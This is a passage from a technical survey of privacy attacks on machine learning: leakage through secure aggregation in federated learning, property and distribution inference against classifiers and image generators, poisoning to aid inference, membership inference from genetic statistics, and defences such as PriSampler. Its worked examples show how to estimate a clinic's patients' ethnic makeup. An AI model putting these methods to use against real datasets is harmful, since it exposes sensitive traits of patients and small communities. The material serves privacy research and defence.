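Secure aggregation is a cryptographic technique that lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any one of them. Each participant adds a secret random number to each value in its update, and the participants arrange for these numbers to add up to zero. Suppose three clinics' updates for one weight are +0.10, +0.02 and +0.03, and their secret numbers are +5, −3 and −2. The server receives 5.10, −2.98 and −1.97. These add up to 0.15, the same as the original updates, so the server gets the correct average of 0.05. Real systems draw the secret numbers from a huge range and use arithmetic that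 wraps around like a clock, so the server learns nothing from a single masked value.

The server now sees the same diluted signal as the other participants, and it can't easily tell which clinic a leak came from. But this protection can fail if different clinics take part in different rounds. Suppose the first and second clinics take part in one round, the second and third in another, and the first and third in another. If each clinic's update stays the same, the server sees totals of 0.12, 0.05 and 0.13. These totals determine the three clinics' individual updates, which are 0.10, 0.02 and 0.03.

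A server can sometimes recover individual updates from their totals without a list of who took part in each round. Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021) note in *Gradient Disaggregation* that federated systems collect statistics from devices to catch problems such as drained batteries. These may include how often each device has trained, for example three times in rounds 1 to 5. They used these counts and the totals to reconstruct the list and then the individual updates. In simulations with random numbers in place of real updates, they recovered the full list for 1,024 participants, a tenth of whom took part in each round.

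They then tried to infer race from updates to a gender classifier trained on LFW. Each participant had 32 photographs, and half of the target's showed people of the race being inferred. The AUC dropped quickly as more participants' updates were added together. It stayed high when the attacker separated the updates first, which also let the attacker tell whose update had revealed the group.

These results depend on the server keeping the shared model fixed between rounds, which a server that follows the protocol wouldn't do. When the model changes, each participant's updates change too, and the equations no longer fit exactly. Lam and colleagues tested this with 100 participants, each with 64 images in batches of eight. The attack recovered the whole list when participants went through their images once or twice per round, 30% of it at four passes, and none at eight. It typically failed when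 the learning rate was ten times higher.

In *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023) point out that the server often doesn't need to reconstruct who took part in each round, because it chooses the participants. Their attack also works while the model changes. For each participant, it recovers a few weighted sums of the update's values, chosen to indicate the property of interest, which leaves less room for error than recovering millions of individual values. They used it to find out which participants had a particular record and which were sabotaging the model, not to infer demographics. It could presumably be adapted to ethnicity if a few weighted sums of an update were enough to separate the groups.

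Solving equations in this way doesn't work if all ten clinics take part in every round, because every total then contains the same ten updates. But if one clinic misses a round, that could weaken the protection, because the difference between that round's total and the previous one is roughly the missing clinic's update plus any changes in the other nine. Small federations that use secure aggregation therefore have a reason to keep participation steady.

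Hiding individual updates also doesn't protect information that remains in their total. Participant-level differential privacy limits this leakage too, but Melis and colleagues couldn't get their gender classifier to learn with it when training with up to 30 participants.

### Larger models and adapters

Melis et al. and Li et al. used small networks and low-resolution faces. Li et al. found that changing the width of their networks made little difference to the attack, but even their wider networks were far smaller than today's large vision models.

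Gradient inversion, a different attack on updates, has turned out to be harder on modern models. The attacker tries to rebuild the training images by searching for pictures that would produce the same gradient. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested this on modern image classifiers and object detectors in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. They concluded that reconstruction is improbable in realistic configurations if the server follows the protocol, even when the update comes from a single image. Their conclusion doesn't cover attackers who already have a good statistical model of what the images look like.

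Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot project that was not extended after the national privacy authority concluded that the model updates might expose sensitive information. Two healthcare providers had used federated learning on tabular data, rather than images, to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital.

A model update may clearly indicate a participant's group even when it contains too little information to reconstruct any one picture, so the results on gradient inversion are not evidence that updates hide ethnicity. To reconstruct a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker has to get most of about 150,000 numbers roughly right. Inferring a group only requires choosing between a few categories, and the attacker can combine evidence from many photographs and rounds.

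The attack requires the model to separate the groups internally, which large models often do. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) reports that simple classifiers could predict gender from the features of several large vision-language models with about 99.9% accuracy. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) predicted sex from the features of five brain-scan models, with accuracy, averaged over the two sexes, ranging from 68% to 95%. Chest X-ray models also encode race, as the previous section described. These results concern features rather than gradients, but features are one of the two quantities used to compute a gradient.

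Participants who adapt a large model often don't send updates for all its weights. They may freeze the original model and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights. In the most popular kind, LoRA, the change to a weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, B and A. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix has a million weights, while B and A might have 4,000 each. *DP-FedLoRA* (2025) describes a federated system where participants send the server only these two matrices.

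Sending fewer numbers doesn't necessarily remove the leak. The gradient for A is still an error multiplied by the features entering the layer. B compresses the error, in this example from 1,000 numbers to four, but leaves the features unchanged. Once training has moved B away from its usual starting value of zero, the gradient for A therefore depends on both the error and the features, as in the small example.

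Some evidence suggests that adapters reveal who was in their training images. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) trained 3,900 adapters for an image generator, each on 21 photographs of one celebrity, and tried to predict five facial attributes from each adapter's weights. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) later predicted facial attributes from adapters with an AUC of 0.90, without running the model or seeing any images. It reports one figure for all the attributes together and none for race.

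The method made a big difference. Simpler classifiers that used the numbers in B and A directly had AUCs of only 0.49 to 0.61, because many different pairs of matrices have the same product. For example, doubling B and halving A changes the numbers but not what the adapter does. Han and colleagues avoid this problem by first converting each adapter into a standard form. The problem may be smaller in federated learning, where participants usually start each round from the same adapter.

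These were finished adapters, each trained on one person or a narrow set of images. A hospital's update would be a smaller change based on many patients, so the figure of 0.90 may not hold there. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) shows that a server can also recover private training data from adapter gradients if it breaks the protocol by tampering with the model it sends out.

The near-perfect scores of Melis and colleagues came from attacks with two participants, where each batch contained either only members of one group or none of them. The results most plausibly carry over to a few organizations with very different patients, or to a server that sees each organization's update. The clinic with 95% of its patients from one community fits that description well. An attacker who sees only the combined update from thousands of phones would probably learn almost nothing about any one owner's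 ethnicity.

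## Estimating a dataset's composition from a finished model

An attacker who never sees a model update may still have access to the finished model, for example because its owner sells it or offers it online. Suppose the clinic in the example trains a lesion classifier on its own 2,000 photographs, 95% of which show members of the community, and puts the classifier online. A competitor knows from the census that the community makes up 70% of the district's residents, and wants to know what share of the clinic's patients belong to it. To find out, the competitor has to look for behaviour in the classifier that changes with the composition of the training data.

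### The inference game

Suri and Evans define property inference as a game in which the attacker must decide which of two equally likely compositions the trainer used, such as 70% or 95% members of the group. Guessing would be right half the time. The attacker knows both candidate compositions and can get other photographs from the same general population, but never sees the training data. In Suri and Evans's experiments, the trainer's and the attacker's data don't overlap, so the attacker can't win by recognizing particular pictures.

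If one of the two compositions contains nobody from the group, the game becomes a test of whether the group is present at all, as *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) points out.

The idea predates the game. *Distribution inference risks* (Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues, 2022) credits Ateniese and colleagues with identifying the problem. They attacked two older kinds of model, support vector machines and hidden Markov models, and could infer the accent of the speakers whose recordings had trained a speech recognition system. Ganju and colleagues extended the attack to small neural networks in 2018, and Suri and Evans then extended it to convolutional networks, the standard type for images at the time. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) applied the idea to large language models.

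### How the attacks work

The simplest attack is the *loss test*. The attacker assembles two test sets, one for each candidate composition, and guesses the composition of the set on which the model is more accurate. Suppose the clinic's model is correct on 90% of members' photographs and 80% of other people's. Its accuracy is 87% on a test set with 70% members and 89.5% on one with 95%, so the attacker guesses 95%. The attacker needs labelled photographs and the model's predictions, but doesn't have to train any models.

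The loss test often fails because one group may be easier for the model to predict, whatever its share of the training data. In this example, the attacker would answer "95%" for any model that is more accurate on members, even if members made up only 70% of its training data.

The *threshold test* corrects for this by estimating what accuracy to expect from each composition. The attacker trains shadow models on each composition (50 in Suri and Evans's experiments) and checks which test set better separates the two kinds of model. Suppose that on the test set with 95% members, the shadow models average 88% accuracy if trained on the 70% composition and 90% if trained on the 95% one. The attacker might then set a cut-off at 89%. The clinic's model scores 89.5%, so the attacker answers "95%". The attack still requires only the target model's answers, but the attacker needs enough data to train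 the shadow models.

A *meta-classifier* is a model that takes another model as input and predicts the composition of that model's training data. Suri and Evans's version needs white-box access because its input is the model's weights. They trained it on 800 shadow models per composition, which takes far more computation than the threshold test. The neurons in a layer have no fixed order, so two networks can compute the same function but list their neurons differently, and a simple classifier would treat them as different. Ganju and colleagues solved this problem by passing each neuron's weights through the same small function and adding up the results, since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Other meta-classifiers avoid the problem by using the models' outputs on a fixed set of pictures, so they need only black-box access.

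### Measuring the leak in samples

An attack's accuracy is hard to interpret on its own, because some compositions are easier to tell apart than others. An attack that is 95% accurate at telling 50% from 52% has revealed much more than one that is 95% accurate at telling 50% from 100%. Suri and Evans therefore ask how many random examples from the training distribution would allow an optimal guesser to do equally well. They call this number n_leaked and calculate it as

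n_leaked = log(4ω(1 − ω)) ÷ log(r)

Here ω is the attack's accuracy, and r is the larger of two ratios. The first is the smaller share divided by the larger one, and the second is the same ratio for the shares of people outside the group.

Suppose an attack can tell 20% from 50% with 75% accuracy. Then 4ω(1 − ω) is 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75, and r is the larger of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 and 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625. So n_leaked is log(0.75) ÷ log(0.625), or about 0.6 of a sample. For an attack with 95% accuracy, n_leaked would be about 2.4 for telling 50% from 100%, and 42 for telling 50% from 52%.

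These numbers are minimums, because the formula uses an upper limit on accuracy that a real guesser may fall well short of. To tell 20% from 50% with 75% accuracy, someone would need to see four random training photographs, answering "50%" if at least two showed members and "20%" otherwise. The measure is useful for comparing attacks, but "0.6 of a sample" makes the leak sound smaller than it is.

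### Results for faces, X-rays and census records

Suri and Evans tested the attacks on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They trained networks to detect smiles and tried to infer the share of women in the training data, then trained others to predict gender and tried to infer the share of young people. They also tried to infer the share of girls from models trained on hand X-rays to predict whether a child was older than 11. For models that predicted income from census records, they tried to infer the share of women or of White people.

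To be right 75% of the time, the best attack needed a gap of about 50 percentage points between the two candidate shares for women in CelebA, but only about 20 points for girls in the X-rays. The meta-classifier takes more computation than the threshold test, yet the threshold test beat it in about 30% of the experiments.

A real attacker would rarely have exactly two candidates in mind, so Suri and Evans also trained meta-classifiers to estimate the share directly. For this task they use a different formula:

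n_leaked = a(1 − a) ÷ (average squared error)

where a is the true share. It follows from ordinary sampling. If someone estimates a share from n random photographs, the average squared error is a(1 − a) ÷ n. The reported average of n_leaked was 10.6 for women in CelebA. At a true share of 50%, this corresponds to a squared error of 0.25 ÷ 10.6 = 0.024, and its square root gives a typical error of about 15 percentage points. For the hand X-rays, the average was 269.4, which corresponds to about 3 points.

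An average of n_leaked can be misleading, however, because an attacker who always guesses 50% is nearly right whenever the true share is close to 50%. Over true shares from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 points, this blind guess would average an n_leaked of 7.9, even excluding the 50% case, where it is exactly right. The reported averages for age in CelebA (5.1) and race in the census records (6.0) are both lower. Suri and Evans also report squared errors, which are easier to interpret. The table converts these into typical errors and compares them with the errors from always guessing 50%.

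| Data and target | Typical error of the attack | Typical error of guessing 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, share of girls | 3 points | 20 points |
| CelebA, share of women | 17 points | 32 points |
| CelebA, share of young people | 22 points | 32 points |
| Census, share of women | 23 points | 32 points |
| Census, share of White people | 30 points | 32 points |

The figures for guessing differ because the X-ray tests covered only shares from 20% to 80%. The clinic's competitor would learn something valuable from the X-ray attack, since its 3-point error is small compared with the 25-point gap between the census figure and the true share. The CelebA attack would be much less useful. Its estimates also tended towards 50%, so it would probably give a figure well below 95%.

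The image results concern sex and age, and the only result for race comes from census records, where the attack barely beat guessing. These results don't show how much race leaks from face images. Suri and Evans couldn't explain why the X-ray models leaked so much more than the others.

Some of the higher accuracies in earlier work apparently came from meta-classifiers detecting something other than a group's share of the data. Ganju and colleagues reported that theirs was 97% accurate in telling census data with 38% women from data with 65%. Suri and Evans reproduced this result, but the attacker's data overlapped with the trainer's, and changing the share of women could also change the size of the dataset or the balance of its labels. When they corrected these problems, accuracy fell to 62%.

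### A stronger attack with fewer shadow models

Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, introduced a black-box attack that checks whether the target model's predictions are closer to those of shadow models trained on one composition or the other. The distance between two predictions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a shadow model gives cancer a probability of p and the target model gives it q, the distance is

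p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

Suppose the clinic's model gives one photograph a 75% probability of cancer. A shadow model trained on the 70% composition gives it 60%, and one trained on the 95% composition gives it 80%. Their distances from the clinic model's prediction are 0.054 and 0.007, so this photograph is evidence for the 95% composition. The attacker averages the distances over many photographs to get one vote for a composition from each pair of shadow models.

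The table shows how accurately this attack and two earlier ones could tell a share of 20% from a share of 50%.

| Data and target | Threshold test | White-box meta-classifier | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, women | 54% | 58% | 90% |
| CelebA, young people | 50% | 81% | 86% |
| Hand X-rays, girls | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Census, women | 50% | 79% | 90% |
| Census, White people | 53% | 74% | 92% |

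The figures for race show that it is risky to call a model safe because one attack failed. In this table, a model that looks almost perfectly private under the threshold test leaks a lot to a better attack that needs no extra access to its weights. These results aren't directly comparable with those from Suri and Evans's tests, which used an older version of the census data.

The new attack also needs fairly few shadow models. Its accuracy for race, averaged over comparisons between a 50% share and other shares from 0% to 100%, was 77.2% with five shadow models per composition, 83.7% with 50, and 84.7% with 400. For women in CelebA, the average was 73.9% with five and 85.3% with 50.

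Suri and colleagues also tried to infer the share of Hispanic patients from models trained on Texas hospital records. They report an average accuracy of 82.4% in their table of results, but describe virtually no leakage from that dataset in their discussion. The result is weak evidence for or against leakage until someone resolves this contradiction.

A model can reveal a group's share of its training data even when membership is uncorrelated with the task. Suri and colleagues tested four pairs of tasks and attributes in CelebA, with correlations of roughly 0, 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. The attack's average accuracy was 62%, 85%, 86% and 77%, respectively, so it was lowest where there was no correlation but didn't otherwise rise steadily with it. In the uncorrelated pair, where the task was to detect an open mouth and the attribute was wavy hair, the older white-box meta-classifier reached 86%.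 A clinic therefore can't rule out a leak by checking that ethnicity and cancer are uncorrelated in its data.

The attacker in these tests usually knew a lot about how the trainer had built the model. Average accuracy for women in CelebA fell from 85% to 71% when the attacker used a ready-made face recognition network to extract features but the trainer had trained a network from scratch. If the model returned a label such as "smiling" without a probability, accuracy fell to 78%. For the X-rays, accuracy stayed at 88% or higher even when the attacker and the trainer used different kinds of network.

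All these attacks require data similar to the trainer's. A competitor attacking the lesion classifier needs many skin photographs labelled with both diagnosis and ethnicity, and few dermatology datasets record race. Another clinic in the same city may have such photographs, but an outsider probably doesn't.

### Why a model's behaviour depends on composition

Hartmann and colleagues identify three reasons why a model can leak the composition of its training data.

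One reason a finished model can reveal its dataset's composition is that the correct prediction can depend on that composition. Suppose a type of dark spot is cancerous in 10% of community members who have it and in 30% of other people who have it, and the photograph doesn't show which group the patient belongs to. If the spot is equally common in both groups and 95% of the patients in the dataset are members, 11% of the spots are cancerous (0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 30%). If 70% are members, 16% are cancerous. An accurate classifier therefore gives such a spot an 11% probability of cancer in the first case and 16% in the second, and anyone who knows the rates in the two groups can calculate the composition from that probability.

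This may help to explain the hand X-ray results. Girls' bones mature earlier than boys', so similar-looking hands can indicate different ages in girls and boys. A model trained mostly on girls would learn a different relationship between bones and age than one trained mostly on boys, although Suri and Evans didn't test this explanation.

A model can also leak the composition of its training data because it is too simple to represent the true relationship. Suppose the true relationship is y = x + 1, but the model can only learn y = bx. If all the training examples have x = 1, then y = 2 and the model learns b = 2. If they all have x = 2, then y = 3 and it learns b = 1.5. The true relationship is the same in both cases, but you can tell from b which examples the model was trained on. Similarly, a small image classifier that can't fit two groups equally well may fit the larger one better.

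The remaining reason is that datasets are finite. If 95% of the clinic's 2,000 photographs show members, the model has only 100 photographs of other people to learn from, compared with 600 if 70% show members. Random error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so the model's predictions for non-members would be about 2.4 times as erratic with 100 photographs as with 600.

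Hartmann and colleagues tested each mechanism separately, using small networks and artificial data. Models that fitted the data better leaked more when the correct predictions differed between the two compositions, but less when the correct predictions were the same. In the second case, larger training sets also reduced the leak. A developer who collects more data may therefore reduce one kind of leak while worsening another. Because the data were artificial, the experiments don't establish which mechanism matters most for faces or skin.

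Suri and colleagues' results suggest that an important reason models leak their dataset's composition is that they learn the task well. Across their experiments, more accurate models tended to leak more. In most cases the risk was already high after one pass through the training data, and it fell only after the model began to overfit, or learn details that don't carry over to new examples. Overfitting is a poor defence, because it makes membership inference easier.

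Composition can also reveal who contributed data. Suppose the other nine clinics, with 5% members each, pool their photographs, and the clinic may have joined them. The pooled data contain 14% members if it takes part and 5% if it doesn't, so an attacker who could tell these shares apart would learn whether it took part. Hartmann and colleagues call this distributional membership inference. The attacker needs only a good idea of what the clinic's patients look like as a group, not any of its photographs.

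### Attackers who can add training data

An attacker who can add examples to the training data, a technique called poisoning, can learn more than one who only studies the finished model. The added examples make the model's output for a chosen input depend on how common the group is in that data.

Suppose one in ten photographs of community members shows a kind of mole that other people don't have, and 40% of these moles are cancerous. If 70% of the clinic's 2,000 photographs show members, they include 140 such moles, of which 56 are cancerous and 84 harmless. If 95% show members, there are 190, of which 76 are cancerous and 114 harmless. In both cases, a model that predicts the more common label would classify these moles as harmless.

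Now the attacker adds 33 photographs of these moles, less than 2% of the data, all labelled as cancer. With 70% members, there are 89 cancer labels and 84 harmless ones, so the model's answer changes to "cancer". With 95%, there are 109 cancer labels and 114 harmless ones, so the answer is still "harmless". The attacker can therefore tell the two compositions apart by submitting one photograph of such a mole, even if the model returns only a label.

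*Property Inference From Poisoning* (2021) uses this effect and proves that it works for a nearly optimal learning method. Real models are less predictable, so an attacker would use many photographs rather than one. Suri and colleagues report that the attack worked less well on more complex models. *SNAP* (2022) extends the approach to estimate a group's share without candidate values and to test whether the group is present. It aims to add so little data that the model performs its task about as well as before, which would make the tampering harder to notice.

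This kind of attack is most plausible when a dataset accepts contributions from strangers or when several organizations train a model together. In the ten-clinic federation, any clinic could mislabel some of its own photographs.

### Newer tests, and race in face images

Most of the image results above come from small networks, or from small networks placed on top of a pretrained one. Liu and colleagues tested composition attacks on ResNet18, DenseNet121 and VGG19, three widely used architectures. With ResNet18 and a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, their black-box meta-classifier inferred the share of animal pictures with 89% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 96% when they also measured how much each test picture had to change before the model gave a different answer. This helps because the composition of the training data affects how close a picture lies to the boundary between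 two answers. The study shows that larger networks can leak composition, but it did not test whether they leak race. Its other targets were arched eyebrows in faces and indoor scenes in photographs of places.

Naidu (2026), in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, tested race in face images while studying a defence. Naidu took a ResNet-18 pretrained on other images, trained it on White faces alone to predict whether people were over 30, and compared its accuracy on White and non-White faces. The gap averaged 7.1 percentage points over ten runs. The paper treats gaps below 10 points as indistinguishable, so by its standard an attacker would have learned nothing.

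That standard makes the model look safer than it is. With 1,000 test faces from each group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points, so an attacker could easily detect one of 7.1. Interpreting the gap is harder, because age may simply be easier to predict for White faces in this dataset. An attacker could check this by training shadow models on faces from a mix of groups, but Naidu tried only the loss test.

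The experiment also concerns an extreme case, in which one group is missing. Using census data, Naidu varied the share of men more gradually. The accuracy gap between the two test sets was at most 1.6 points when men made up 50% to 90% of the training data, but it jumped to 13.9 points when they made up all of it. Comparing accuracies may therefore reveal that a group is absent but little about its share. The clinic's competitor would probably need shadow models to tell 70% from 95%, since the training data would contain both groups either way.

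## Estimating composition from generated images and published statistics

Composition is much easier to infer from a model that generates images than from a classifier. A generative model learns to produce images that resemble its training data, so a group's share of the output tends to follow its share of the data. Suppose the clinic trains such a model on its 2,000 photographs and puts it online so that medical students can practise on artificial moles and rashes. The competitor no longer needs shadow models, because it can generate 1,000 images, use a classifier to label whether each one shows a member of the community, and count those that do.

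### Correcting the count

Suppose the generator reproduces the clinic's 95% exactly, and the competitor's classifier recognizes 90% of members and wrongly flags 10% of other people. It will flag about 86% of the images (0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 10%). For 1,000 images, the standard error, the typical random error from limited sampling, is √(0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 1,000), or 1.1 percentage points. The competitor might report 86%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 88%, which excludes the clinic's true figure of 95%.

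A competitor who knows the classifier's error rates can correct the count:

share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

This gives (0.86 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.95. The correction also divides the standard error by 0.80, which raises it to 1.4 points. The interval is now about 92% to 98%, far above the census figure of 70%.

The correction works only if the error rates are accurate for these images. Suppose the competitor measured them on photographs from another country, and the classifier actually recognizes only 60% of the local community's members. It would flag 57.5% of the images, and the corrected share would be 59%, with an interval of 56% to 63%. The competitor would confidently conclude that the community is underrepresented among the clinic's patients, when it is heavily overrepresented. Generating more images would narrow the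 interval without correcting the estimate.

In *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021) used a ready-made gender classifier on generated images to estimate the share of men in a dataset of Asian faces. When the true share was 30%, the average estimate was 59%. Most of the error came from the classifier, which gave an estimate of 56% on the real training images. Sampling error would be small, with a standard error of about a third of a percentage point for the 20,000 generated images used in the main experiments. Another ready-made classifier gave good estimates for the same faces.

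### Results for GANs and diffusion models

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a second network trained to distinguish those images from real ones. Zhou and colleagues trained GANs on data in which the target group's share ranged from 30% to 70%. The attack's estimates of that share were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points for men in CelebA and 9.7 points for young people in the Asian face dataset. Always answering 50% would give an average error of 12 points, so the estimate for age was barely useful. The age classifier was only about 80% accurate. If it misclassified both age groups equally often, its mistakes would explain about half of the error, and the correction above would remove that half.

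Many newer image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. In *PriSampler*, Hu and Pang (2023) trained 20 diffusion models on CelebA images, of which 10% to 50% showed men. Their attack estimated that share from generated images with errors of 0 to 6.8 percentage points, and the estimates became stable after about 500 images. The estimates tended to be more accurate for better generators.

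Hu and Pang also attacked public models that other researchers had trained on 70,000 faces from Flickr, and report errors of at most 4 points. That dataset has no labels, so they treated their classifier's count of the training images as the truth. Any bias in the classifier would affect both that count and the attack's estimate, and would largely cancel out in the reported errors, but it would still affect a real attacker's estimate.

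Neither study measured race in generated images. Hu and Pang measured race for a diffusion model that generates artificial census records. Race is a column in those records, so the attacker doesn't need a classifier.

| Racial category in the census data | Share of training data | Share of generated records |
|---|---|---|
| White | 85.34% | 88.15% |
| Black | 9.64% | 8.88% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 3.21% | 1.90% |
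| American Indian or Eskimo | 0.98% | 0.62% |
| Other | 0.83% | 0.45% |

The errors are small in percentage points, but each of the three smallest groups lost between 37% and 46% of its share. With 50,000 generated records, chance can't explain this. Some of the face models also underproduced a minority. One trained on 10% men generated about 7% men with two of the three sampling methods. Classifier error probably wasn't the cause, because the classifier found about 10% men in the output of another kind of diffusion model trained on the same share.

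The evidence on diffusion models is limited. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of the models' safety, bases its account of this risk on Hu and Pang's study.

### When output shares are misleading

A GAN's generator sometimes learns to produce only a few kinds of picture that the second network misclassifies as real, which is called mode collapse. If this happened to the clinic's generator, the 5% of non-members might disappear from its output, and the competitor would infer that the share of members was 100%.

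Generators that follow text prompts create a different problem, because a prompt selects only part of what the model has learned. Many also have a setting called guidance, which makes images match the prompt more closely and can exaggerate correlations. Suppose all ten clinics train a generator on their pooled photographs, 14% of which show members of the community. The caption "dark mole" fits 20% of members' photographs and 10% of other people's, so members appear in 25% of the photographs it fits. In an idealized model of guidance, each group's share of the generated images is proportional to its share of the data multiplied by the caption's frequency within that group raised to the power w, the guidance strength. With w = 3, members would appear in 57% of the images (0.14 × 0.2³ = 0.00112, compared with 0.86 × 0.1³ = 0.00086 for other people).

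An attacker might instead look for training examples that a model has memorized and reproduces. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* warns that such examples, at least from language models, are usually not representative of the whole dataset.

The model's owner can also deliberately choose the output shares that an attacker will see, using Hu and Pang's defence, PriSampler. The owner first generates some images, labels them with a classifier, and goes back to their partly denoised versions. A simple algorithm then finds the direction that best separates, say, men from women among these versions. To make a new image, the sampler pauses at the same stage, pushes the noisy image towards one side or the other, and finishes removing the noise. If it pushes half of the images each way, about 50% of the output images show men, even if only 10% of the training images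 did.

The attacker's estimates were on average within one point of 50%. For the census records, PriSampler produced exactly 20% for each of the five racial categories. The owner could also balance the output by discarding images, but when men make up 10% of the output, this wastes 80% of the images. PriSampler avoids the waste but makes the faces less realistic and less varied. It also works only while the owner controls the sampling, because anyone with the model's weights can use an ordinary sampler.

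*Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. After the usual training, the method rewards the model for outputs that move a group's share towards a chosen target, such as a published statistic. If the clinic's generator showed group members in 70% of its outputs, matching the census share, the competitor would learn nothing new.

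However, changing one share may not hide the original if related attributes still reveal it. In the earlier example, one in ten photographs of members shows a kind of mole that other people don't have. Suppose the clinic adjusts its generated images so that only 50% appear to show members, but 9.5% still show the moles. A competitor who knows how common the moles are among members can calculate the original share of members as 0.095 ÷ 0.10 = 95%.

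*QuanText* (Wang, Lin and Fanti, 2026) makes this objection to PriSampler and proposes a defence for releasing text datasets that also changes the related attributes. The defence lists possible compositions, picks one at random from those closest to the real composition, and has a language model rewrite the records to fit. Under ideal conditions, this limits how much the release can improve an attacker's chance of guessing the secret share. If the limit is a factor of e^0.5, an attacker with a 20% chance before the release has at most a 33% chance after it.

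### Detecting whether a group is present at all

Counting works badly for very small groups. Suppose two of the clinic's 2,000 photographs show people from another community. If the generator reproduces this 0.1% share, about ten of 10,000 generated images will show members of that community. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of other people will add about 100 false positives, give or take ten. That variation is about as large as the number of images that do show the group, so the count will hardly reveal whether the clinic's photographs include it.

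*Property existence inference* tests only whether the training data contain anyone from the group. A positive result for a small community can be revealing because it concerns only a few people, and neighbours may be able to identify them.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Property Existence Inference against Generative Models*, developed an attack for this purpose. The attacker collects a few pictures of the group and generates many images from the model, typically 10,000. A neural network converts both sets into embeddings, and the attacker measures how similar each generated image is to each collected picture. The attacker uses only the closest matches, because a rare group would influence only a few images. The attacker also corrects for generated images that resemble almost everything, and uses shadow models to choose a cut-off.

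The attack detected whether a particular car model was in the training data with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.97, compared with 0.66 to 0.87 for counting, even though each car model made up at most 0.1% of the data. It was much worse at detecting particular people from photographs of their faces, with AUCs of 0.62 to 0.64, although more pictures of each person raised the AUC above 0.74.

Wang and colleagues also tried to infer whether Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, had been trained on particular artists' work, and report an AUC of 0.75. This may be too high because they chose artists whose style the model could already imitate well. They also couldn't be sure that any real artist was absent from the training data, so they used photographs altered to look like oil paintings as the comparison. The attack may partly have detected the difference between real and artificial paintings.

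The experiments didn't test ethnic groups. Similar categories were harder to tell apart, with AUCs of only 0.66 to 0.67 for kinds of dog, so a community that looks much like its neighbours would presumably be hard to detect. Distinctive dress or body markings could make detection easier.

### Tables and averages

A clinic that releases neither a model nor images may still publish statistics. A table of patients by ethnicity gives the composition directly, and small numbers can expose individuals. If the table shows that both patients from a small community had melanoma, anyone who knows that someone from that community was a patient learns that person's diagnosis. Two tables published a month apart can also expose patients who joined in between, because subtracting one from the other isolates them. Repeated fairness measurements carry the same risk.

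Published averages can reveal a dataset's ethnic composition even if ethnicity is not among the published statistics. Suppose the clinic publishes the average of each feature that a network computes from its photographs, so that other clinics can check whether theirs are similar. One feature averages 0.80 for members of the community and 0.30 for other people, and the clinic's average is 0.775. The formula for correcting a classifier also works here, with the feature's average in place of the flagged share, and gives (0.775 − 0.30) ÷ (0.80 − 0.30) = 95%. This estimate is equally vulnerable to bias. If the clinic's camera lowered the feature by 0.05 in every photograph, the average would be 0.725 and the estimate would be 85%.

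### How averages revealed participants in genetic studies

Geneticists discovered in 2008 that averages can also reveal whether a particular person is in a dataset. The human genome has many places, called SNPs, where people commonly differ by a single letter. Most SNPs have two versions, A and B, and a person has two copies of each SNP, so a person's share of A at each one is 0, 0.5 or 1. Disease studies used to publish their patients' average share of A at hundreds of thousands of SNPs, because researchers assumed these averages couldn't identify anyone.

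Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that they could. Their test requires the person's DNA profile and the averages for a reference population of similar ancestry. For each SNP, it calculates

D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|

where Y is the person's share of A, Pop is the reference population's and M is the study's. D is positive if the person is closer to the study than to the reference population. The test then checks whether the average of D over all SNPs is further above zero than chance would explain.

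A single SNP gives almost no evidence of whether someone took part in a study. In a study of 100 people, if the population's share of A is 0.40, a participant's own DNA raises D by about 0.003 on average, while chance differences between the study and the population are typically about 0.035. Averaged over 10,000 independent SNPs of this kind, the effect is still 0.003, but the chance variation falls to 0.00035. Homer and colleagues tested the method on physical mixtures of DNA from two to more than 200 people, and could detect people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA.

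In response, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, restricted access to such averages, according to *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*. Later work suggested the danger was narrower than it had seemed. Braun, Rowe and colleagues (2009), in *Needles in the Haystack*, found that the test's results are sensitive to its assumptions, which makes it hard to set a reliable cut-off. Bacanu (2017), in *Sharing extended summary data from contemporary genetics studies*, considers the threat unlikely for contemporary studies. He cites Visscher and Hill's finding that, in an ethnically homogeneous study, the test's power depends roughly on the number of independent SNPs divided by the number of people. In 2019 the NIH again allowed broad sharing of summary results from most studies, according to *Haplotype-based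 membership inference from summary genomic data*.

Ancestry can also distort the test's results. If 95% of a study's participants belong to one community and the reference population is the whole city, members of that community will tend to be closer to the study whether or not they took part. A high score would then indicate a person's ethnicity rather than their participation.

### What carries over to images

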